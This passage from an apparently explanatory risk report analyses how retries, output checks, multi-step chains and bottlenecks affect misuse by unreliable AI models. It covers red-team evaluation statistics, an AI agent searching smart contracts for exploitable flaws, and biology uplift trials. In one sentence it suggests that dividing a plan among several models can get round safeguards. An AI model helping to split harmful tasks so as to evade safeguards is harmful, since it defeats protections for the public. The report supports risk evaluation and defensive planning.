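Attackers who don't care which target they hit can avoid most of this problem by moving on after each failure. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of all servers and 0.1% of the time on the other half. An attacker who picks one server at random and stays with it needs 505 attempts on average, because the hard servers take an average of 1,000. An attacker who tries a new server every time needs about 20. Each failure also makes it more likely that the server is a hard one. After 30 failures on the same server, the chance that the next attempt will work has fallen from about 5% to 0.5%.

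Meir and colleagues proved that when attempts are independent and the difficulty of each problem is unknown, the best strategy is to move on to another problem after every failure. In their test on records of an AI agent fixing real software bugs, this strategy solved as many problems as staying with each one until it was solved, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Most ransomware gangs can use this approach because many companies would make acceptable victims, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files cannot switch to another target.

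In a project with Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how profitable a wide search could be. In a simulation, an agent running on GPT-5 made one attempt to attack each of 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It found exploitable flaws in two, a success rate of 0.07%. Each attempt cost $1.22 on average, so each success cost $1,738, but it brought in an average of $1,847, for a profit of $109.

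Two successes are too few to show that such an attack would reliably make money. Another search with the same underlying success rate might easily find none or five, and the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. But most of the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers could screen out unpromising contracts in advance.

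Retrying also helps less when the chance of success differs between users, so a group that could recruit twenty novices would be more likely to succeed than one novice who tried twenty times.

### When failures are expensive

Computing is often the smallest part of an attempt's cost. Irregular applies its measure mainly to cyberattacks, some of which need no physical work. If each attempt instead took $5,000 of laboratory supplies and three weeks of work, with the same 1.7% success rate as in Irregular's first example, the expected cost per success would be about $294,000. One person making the attempts one at a time would need more than three years on average. A person with one small laboratory generally can't make hundreds of attempts at once, as software agents can.

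Some failures also prevent further attempts. A network's owner may notice a break-in and fix the flaw, a supplier may report a suspicious order, or a poison may harm the person preparing it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure has a probability q of ending the series, the attacker's overall chance of success is p/(p + (1 − p)q), even with unlimited attempts. Every such series ends in either a success or a failure that stops it, and the formula gives the probability that it ends in a success.

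| Success rate per attempt | No failure ends the series | 1% of failures end it | 10% of failures end it | 50% of failures end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

Even a small risk that a failed attempt will end the series greatly reduces the value of an unreliable model to an attacker. If one failure in ten ends the series, an attacker whose model works half the time still has a 91% chance of eventual success, but one whose model works 1% of the time has only a 9% chance. A developer that bans accounts after suspicious requests creates a similar risk for the attacker.

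Irregular draws much the same distinction. It considers its measure most relevant to attackers who have limited resources, can choose among many systems and face few consequences when they fail. Failed cyberattacks often leave the target unchanged, and defenders may struggle to distinguish them from ordinary traffic. The measure is less suitable for a skilled group, often linked to a state, that wants to enter a specific, well-guarded system. A failure there can alert the defenders, permanently close that route or cause a political crisis. Irregular suggests that a high chance of success within a few attempts could matter more to such attackers than cost.

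Attackers can sometimes avoid these risks by testing their attacks in private. Anyone can download a copy of a popular open-source program, let a model attack it a thousand times and use only the exploit that works. The defenders may then see a single attempt, which will probably succeed. Rehearsing an attack on a company's internal network is harder, because outsiders seldom know exactly how the company has set it up.

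Irregular warns that tests often leave out the defences and monitoring that an attacker would face on a live system, which could change both the success rate and the cost. But attackers may have better tools than the testers or get more out of the same model. Irregular therefore recommends adding a safety margin to any cost estimate.

### What zero successes prove

When a model fails all n attempts, testers can calculate an upper limit on its success rate by finding the rate p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is about 26% after ten failures and about 3% after a hundred. For larger numbers it is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

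This limit means that if the true rate were any higher than 26%, ten attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 26%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to software that detects AI-written text, adds that testers must fix the number of attempts in advance. The attempts must also be independent. A hundred failures with the same badly written prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model, and failures against one server are weak evidence about other servers.

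*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that testers need 299 consecutive failures to rule out a success rate of 1% by this standard, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. An attacker needs the same numbers of attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success at those rates, because both calculations use the same equation.

A test with no successes is therefore reassuring only if it included far more attempts than an attacker could make. After a hundred failures in a row, testers cannot rule out a success rate of just under 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have an almost 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success to be confident that such an attacker had less than a 5% chance. Few developers could afford this for long and expensive tasks, so they may have to rely partly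 on other evidence, such as where the failed runs got stuck.

Irregular treats a complete lack of success as a likely sign that a task is beyond a model's abilities, but it wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. The amount matters because, by the rule of three, if testers spend S dollars without a success, the expected cost per success is probably at least S/3. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests that an attacker with the same tools would have to spend at least about $3,300 per success on average. If the testers gave up after $2, that minimum would be only about 67 cents.

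## What do filtering and combining partial results add?

Filtering lets people benefit from a model that is usually wrong, and combining partial results can complete a task that no single source could finish. Both depend heavily on success checks, which are ways to tell a working output from a failed one before relying on it. The retry formula gives the chance that at least one of many attempts works, but an attacker who can't tell which one worked may be no better off than after a single attempt.

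### How much a success check helps

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the check passes 45 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so 32% of the 140 outputs that pass are right. A second check of the same quality, with mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would leave an average of 40.5 right outputs and 9.5 wrong ones, raising the share that are right to 81%.

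The outputs start with 1 to 19 odds of being right. Each check multiplies these odds by nine, because a right output is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The odds become 9 to 19 after one check and 81 to 19 after two. If only one output in 1,000 were right, the odds would start at 1 to 999, and an output that passed both checks would have only a 7.5% chance of being right. Rarer successes therefore require a better check as well as more attempts.

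Making more attempts does not make the outputs that pass more trustworthy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for a user who picks one passing output at random. After N attempts, the chance of picking a correct output is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes. In the example, a is 4.5% and s is 14%. After a hundred attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one passing output is correct, but the user still has only a 32% chance of picking a correct one.

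This limit matters most to someone who can act only once. A user who can try every passing output will eventually find a right one. That takes 20 tries on average without a check, about three with one check, and between one and two with two checks. The reduction matters little when a try costs a few cents, but a lot when each one takes weeks or risks discovery.

Checks also discard some right outputs. This hardly matters if the model can produce more outputs, but with a single attempt a check can lower the success rate. In records that Iyengar analysed, an AI agent tried to fix software bugs and another model judged each fix. With one attempt per bug, keeping only the fixes that the judge approved lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

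### How well imperfect checks work

One simple check is to ask a model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Iyengar found that the method's accuracy levelled off at about 43% on a set of maths problems, although the model, a small version of Llama 3, had produced at least one right answer to 98% of them.

Combining many weak checks can work much better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had a larger Llama model answer four sets of questions in maths, science and other academic subjects, 100 times per question. They then had 33 other models rate the answers, and gave more weight to the raters that seemed more accurate.

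| How the answer was chosen | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average rating from ten leading raters | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weighted ratings from 33 raters | 87.7% |
| Perfect check | 91.9% |

The weighted ratings achieved about 82% of the improvement a perfect check would have achieved, while choosing the most common answer achieved 16%.

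However, the model was already right most of the time on these questions, and the method was less dependable on harder ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the method had trouble with a set of competition problems that the model rarely answered correctly. On a larger set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that the answers with the highest weighted ratings were right only about 43% of the time. Picking an answer that a single AI judge had accepted did slightly better, at 46% to 49%. A dangerous capability that works 5% of the time is more like these harder cases.

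Adding checks helps little if they all make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong maths answers in Iyengar's data were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. A check that weak would raise the 5% in the earlier example to only about 9%. But on the science questions, using nine judgements cut the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and improved the final choice by up to 4.8 percentage points.

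An answer that passes a check is also less likely to be correct if it took many attempts to get. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined maths solutions that had passed an automatic check. They rejected 28% of the solutions when two attempts had been enough to get a pass, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight. Two AI judges rejected only 24% and 13% of the solutions in the last group. A model that needs many attempts probably can't solve the problem often, so any solution that passes is more likely to have done so by luck. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that, on hard tasks, the chance of accepting a wrong answer can rise with the number of samples.

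### Why software is easier to check than laboratory work

Anyone can check a program by running it, usually within seconds and at almost no cost. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are cheap, accurate and hard to game exist only in formal domains, such as mathematical proof, running code and games with fixed rules. An attacker with a practice copy of the target can check an attack especially well by trying it and seeing whether it gives access.

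Ordinary software tests are less conclusive because they cover only some of the situations a program may have to handle. Iyengar found that the standard tests for one set of programming problems passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Better models make subtler mistakes, so a check may become less effective as models improve.

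Easy checking also helps developers train models. CSIS says AI has advanced faster in cyberattacks than in other dangerous fields partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding.

In a laboratory, a check can take weeks, use up materials and require skill. If 5% of a model's suggestions are right and each physical test takes three weeks, testing them one at a time takes 20 tests on average, or more than a year. An expert who can first screen the suggestions on paper, as accurately as the check in the earlier example, needs about three tests, or nine weeks. A novice may be unable to do this, and may be misled by confident wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

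A failed experiment can also be hard to interpret. If correct instructions work only half the time in unskilled hands, one failure does not show that the instructions were wrong. A suggestion that had a 32% chance of being right still has a 19% chance after one failed test, so the user has to decide whether to repeat the work or abandon a suggestion that may be correct. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skills needed to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually acquire over years of practice. Researchers disagree about how strong this barrier is, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions an analysis according to which it is overstated.

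### Checking a chain of steps

Many harmful goals require several successive steps, and checking and retrying each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. If each of ten steps has an independent 50% chance of success, all ten succeed in one run out of 1,024 on average. If the user can check each step before moving on and try it up to four times, the chance that a step fails drops to 1 in 16, and the chance of completing all ten rises to (15/16)^10, or about 52%.

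| Success rate per attempt at each step | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to four tries | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 10 million | 0.004% | 0.5% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 52% | 99% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The improvement is so large because gains at each step multiply, as *RoboVerify* (2026) explains for robots recovering from mistakes. Allowing four tries less than doubles each step's chance of success, from 50% to 94%, but makes the whole chain more than 500 times as likely to succeed. Checking between steps also saves work. On average, a user who can check only the final result needs 1,024 runs, or 10,240 steps, while one who can check each step and repeat it until it works needs 20 attempts at single steps.

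Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the effect with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 5% of steps wrong and, without checks, completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. In another test, a program checked the result after every four steps and sent the model back to the last correct result if it found an error, and only one of 100 chains failed. Including checks, each chain took the equivalent of about 25 steps on average instead of 16. But the program could always tell whether the result was right, which attackers often can't do.

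When a model rarely makes mistakes and checks take a lot of effort, checking less often can save effort overall, even though more work has to be redone after an error. This doesn't help with a very unreliable model. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula in which, at a 50% success rate per step, checking after every step takes the least total effort, however much effort each check takes, because longer stretches of work so rarely succeed. Checks that take a lot of effort are therefore a particular obstacle to using unreliable models.

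Imperfect checks let errors accumulate. Suppose the same ten steps allow unlimited retries, with a check that passes 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. One in ten accepted results is then wrong, so the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time. Using two independent checks at each step raises that to 88%.

If a model is usually right at each step, voting can replace an outside check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes just over a million moves. They gave the model a strategy, asked it for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often contained mistakes. Every move chosen this way was correct.

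Voting is much less useful for an unreliable capability. If a model is right 90% of the time and has one common wrong answer, the first answer to lead by three votes is right 99.9% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, that falls to 77%. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy because the wrong answer usually wins.

The steps of a real task are seldom independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes many failures to agents not noticing their own first mistake. A person who can spot that mistake and restart from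 the step before it may therefore succeed with a model much more often than its unaided success rate suggests.

### Bottleneck steps

When a task requires every step to succeed, the whole task can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If someone has a 1% chance of completing one step and a model can't help with it, that person's overall chance stays at or below 1%, even if the model makes every other step certain.

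Help with the weakest step can also matter more than a larger increase in average skill. For example, a person who has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps but only a 1% chance at the tenth has at most a 1% chance of completing all ten.

| Help from the model | Average chance per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0.4% |
| Raises the nine strong steps to 99% | 89% | 0.9% |
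| Raises only the weak step to 50% | 86% | 19% |

A model that fails at the weak step half the time helps this person far more than one that is almost perfect at everything else. An average test score could rank the second model higher.

Economists call this kind of production an O-ring process. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) attributes the formal model to a 1993 paper by Kremer, and the name to the faulty seal involved in the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that the effect of automation depends on where the bottlenecks are, not on the average share of work that machines can do. They also note that automating some tasks gives people more time for the rest. If a model took over nine of ten steps, a person who had ten days for each step would have a hundred days for the remaining one. If each ten-day attempt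 at that step had an independent 1% chance of success, the person's overall chance of completing it would rise to almost 10%, even without the model's help on it.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to hacking. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, then looked for the stages that normally take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They propose measuring how much a model reduces the time, effort or expertise those stages require, since a high score on a general hacking challenge may be weak evidence that a real attack has become easier.

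*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that biological attacks are limited most by physical work and tacit knowledge. Large gains in the stages that mainly require information may therefore add little risk unless the later stages also become easier. But according to the paper, some stages offer more than one route, which weakens the bottleneck. If an attacker could try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would work about 27% of the time.

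A model can also add risk without removing the main bottleneck. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, a biological AI model, could ease four of the seven steps in a standard description of a biological attack. Citing a 2020 analysis by Sandberg and Nelson, it argues that this raises the chance of success because it effectively leaves fewer steps that could fail. If each of the seven steps had a 50% chance of success, making four of them certain would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, from 0.8% to 12.5%. If one of the other three had only a 1% chance, the overall chance would still rise sixteenfold, but only from 0.016% to 0.25%. That increase would make little difference to a single attacker, but it could matter if thousands of people tried.

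These calculations treat each step as either a success or a failure, but a step can also partly succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which makes the same simplification, acknowledges that a partial success at one step can change the chances of success at a later one. For example, an intruder might get into a network but leave traces that make it harder to stay hidden.

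### Combining models, tools and people

A second model is most useful when it succeeds where the first one fails. Suppose a task has ten steps. The first model has a 90% chance of completing each step except the eighth, which it can never complete, and the second has a 90% chance of completing the eighth but can't do the others. Neither could finish the task alone, but together they would have a 35% chance on a single run.

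Different models often fail at the same tasks. Iyengar compared a Llama model with Google's Gemma and found that they struggled with many of the same maths problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Dividing the attempts between them raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about five if their failures had been independent. A larger and more varied group can solve more problems. Of 500 software bugs that 175 AI systems had tried to fix, only 26 were never fixed. Dividing a task among several models may also help an attacker get round safeguards, because each model receives only part of the plan.

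Specialised tools can fill gaps a general model leaves, or check its work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that what a biological AI system can do depends partly on the software that lets it plan, call other tools and act on their results.

CSIS describes a biology project that produced a useful result despite a low success rate. Researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of designs for viruses that infect bacteria. They filtered the designs by computer, then made and tested nearly 300. About 5% of those tested (16 designs) worked, and the researchers had the skills and equipment to find them. CSIS concludes that the project provides little evidence about what a novice could do, but that similar models may strengthen a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider.

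People and models can also fill each other's gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field are more likely to use it to work faster and troubleshoot.

Passing work between a person and a model takes extra effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a study of automation in ordinary jobs, argues that the gains depend on how the tasks a model can do are arranged, as well as on how many there are. If a model can do the first five of ten steps, the person takes over once. If it can do only every other step, the work passes between them nine times, and each time the person has to understand what the model has done and prepare what it needs next.

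## What have biology trials found about help that is often wrong or incomplete?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models were no more likely than novices with only the internet to complete a set of tasks resembling the production of a virus, although they got further on most of the tasks. In another study, models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology problems solved at a computer. Both studies used models from 2025. A later reanalysis of the laboratory trial found that its models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

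### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people took part, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' capabilities, not the companies' safeguards.

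Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

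Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
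| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, even on a test that looked only for improvement. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. This larger difference was statistically significant, but the comparison leaves out people who dropped out. The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group.

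Models also helped people make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Based on the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Much of the benefit came at the beginning, when people had to work out an approach and decide what they needed. Help at that stage adds few completed projects if most people then fail at a later step.

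### What the trial can rule out

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The organisers planned it assuming that models would raise the completion rate for the core tasks from about 19% to 40%. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected a rise from 12% to 27%. The observed rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Both predicted increases are well above that range.

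It is still possible that the success rate doubled, as a rise of 6.9 points would take the internet group's rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

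Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis that they added after seeing the results. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.62, and the probability of some benefit is about 86%. If a novice became 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. But in the same analysis, models made a novice only an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Models did not seem to help with assembling DNA, which was one of the hardest tasks.

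These figures come from a setting that was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials discreetly, and did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and they could not work on the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Many also made limited use of the models: 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

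A co-author of the trial writes for METR (2026) that it led several experts to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Many people had expected a larger effect in the laboratory because models had begun to outperform specialists on written tests, with one scoring higher than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. The co-author stresses that the trial covers only one kind of threat, novices learning laboratory work, and provides little direct evidence about teams of experts designing something new. Such trials also go out of date quickly. Developers released four new leading models during this one, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

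### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

The DNA assembly results at first suggested that the models' advice was good but participants lacked the manual skill to use it. The task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, choose a way to join them and do the lab work. By the original count, 60 people in the group with models requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

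Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 of the 60 used the right pieces in their final attempts, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The 12 successes came from these 29.

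The new count changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was 21%. If only 29 had a workable plan, it was up to 41%. At that higher rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have completed the task if all had started with a workable plan. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, bad plans seem to account for a large part of the failure, as does the manual work, since 17 people with a workable plan did not finish.

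Models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to choose, even though they should have been most useful at this step because it needs no laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues had already found that people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. This finding concerns the models' answers, and only another trial can show how many more people would complete the task with them. But it matters for any decision based on the 2025 result, because the next model may eliminate any failures caused by the model's wrong advice about what to use, even if novices become no more skilled. A better model may not help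 much with failures caused by unsteady hands.

### How hard the hands-on skills are to learn

The disagreement over tacit knowledge is partly about which skills the term covers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people use the term both for routine techniques that a student can pick up in weeks and for expert judgement that takes years to develop. The paper estimates how long a novice would need to learn each kind of skill.

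| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that these are easier to acquire than critics suggest. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

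Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learn it from teachers, in groups and with working equipment. A person working in secret may have none of these. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants taught themselves. More than half of those with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. This supports the view that some hands-on skills are less of a barrier than people assume. However, only 12% of the internet-only group produced the harmless virus, even though the trial provided a laboratory.

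Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some so-called tacit knowledge may therefore be hard to write down but easy to show on video. A model that gives only written advice would add little to such demonstrations. Models might help more if they could watch the work and correct it as it happened, though earlier attempts at this were disappointing. When researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that a text-based model with stronger reasoning largely fixed the false instructions, but its long answers slowed people down.

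### Larger gains at a computer

Researchers tested models' help with biological planning before testing their help with laboratory work. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots took less than an hour to suggest candidate pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them. But when researchers added comparison groups with internet access, the benefit looked small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 provided at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without models. These studies used much older models and are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's small in-house trials in 2025 found notable uplift in planning.

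*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a large effect across a wider range of problems. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems. Some were difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, while others involved programming or planning. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could consult several models and compare the answers.

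Accuracy was about 5% among novices with only the internet and just over 17% among those with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio was about 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It is not directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, which is a ratio of success rates, but the effect was clearly larger.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without, while experts scored 31%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI models. On a test of molecular biology, however, novices with models scored 25%, below the experts' 33%.

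Even with this large uplift, novices were still wrong more than four times out of five. Some of their wrong answers may still have been useful, because many questions required picking every true statement from a list, with no credit for a nearly complete answer. But anyone who needed several right answers in a row would usually fail. At 17% accuracy per question, someone would get three independent questions right about once in 200 tries, compared with about once in 8,000 at 5%.

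On one task the models provided no benefit. Participants had to work out a complex virology design, and the organisers gave both groups the scientific paper describing the relevant system. The group with only the internet scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are less useful to people who already have the key source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which makes its result harder to interpret.

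The sample was also small. Ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, though each answered many. Another 47, with backgrounds in science or engineering, did the programming and planning tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have used them better than an ordinary novice would.

Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap between this study and the laboratory trial. A computer-based problem ends when the person gives an answer, whereas in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out. But many people in the laboratory trial also failed at the computational step of choosing pieces of DNA, so the physical work was not the only difficulty. Models from the same period gave good help on some computational problems and bad help on others.

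### Retrying and recognising mistakes

Most participants in the Active Site trial did not succeed within the eight weeks, even though they were allowed unlimited attempts. Those who succeeded at assembling DNA, producing the virus or measuring RNA typically did so on their second attempt. If every attempt had the same small chance of working, successes would be spread more evenly over early and late attempts. It looks more like some people had a workable plan and others did not, although attempts took so long that few people could make many.

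Repeating a wrong plan doesn't make it work, just as repeated attacks don't break into a server that has no flaw. At least 27 people in the group with models still had the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and they needed to find out that their plan was wrong. Some had used the same wrong pieces all along, while others had switched from one wrong combination to another.

The organisers made this easier than usual by giving participants a free, accurate check of whether they had succeeded. Participants could submit the DNA they had made for analysis and get the results within 24 hours. But a failed check shows only that the product is wrong, and the cause could be the choice of pieces, the method or a handling mistake. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a model's wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question.

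Participants noticed that the models were less helpful than they had hoped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. But people can lose trust in a model generally without knowing which of its answers to reject. People who used the models more were also not significantly more successful at growing cells.

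In the computer-based study, 83% of the people with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Yet when people with models were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them badly overconfident. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks of work.

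The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. The novices must have either failed to get the models' best answers or rejected or changed some of them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. But a novice who deferred to a 2025 model when choosing pieces of DNA could easily have ended up with the wrong ones. Trusting the model is a good rule only on tasks where it is usually right, and novices can't easily tell which tasks those are.

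Novices using models sometimes did better than the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, assisted novices scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. A developer that measures only the model's own success rate may therefore overestimate the danger from novices on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

The pilot study at Los Alamos is a small example of what a second try can do. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Half could use a ChatGPT model and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

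| | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every step on the first try | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed every step within two tries | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

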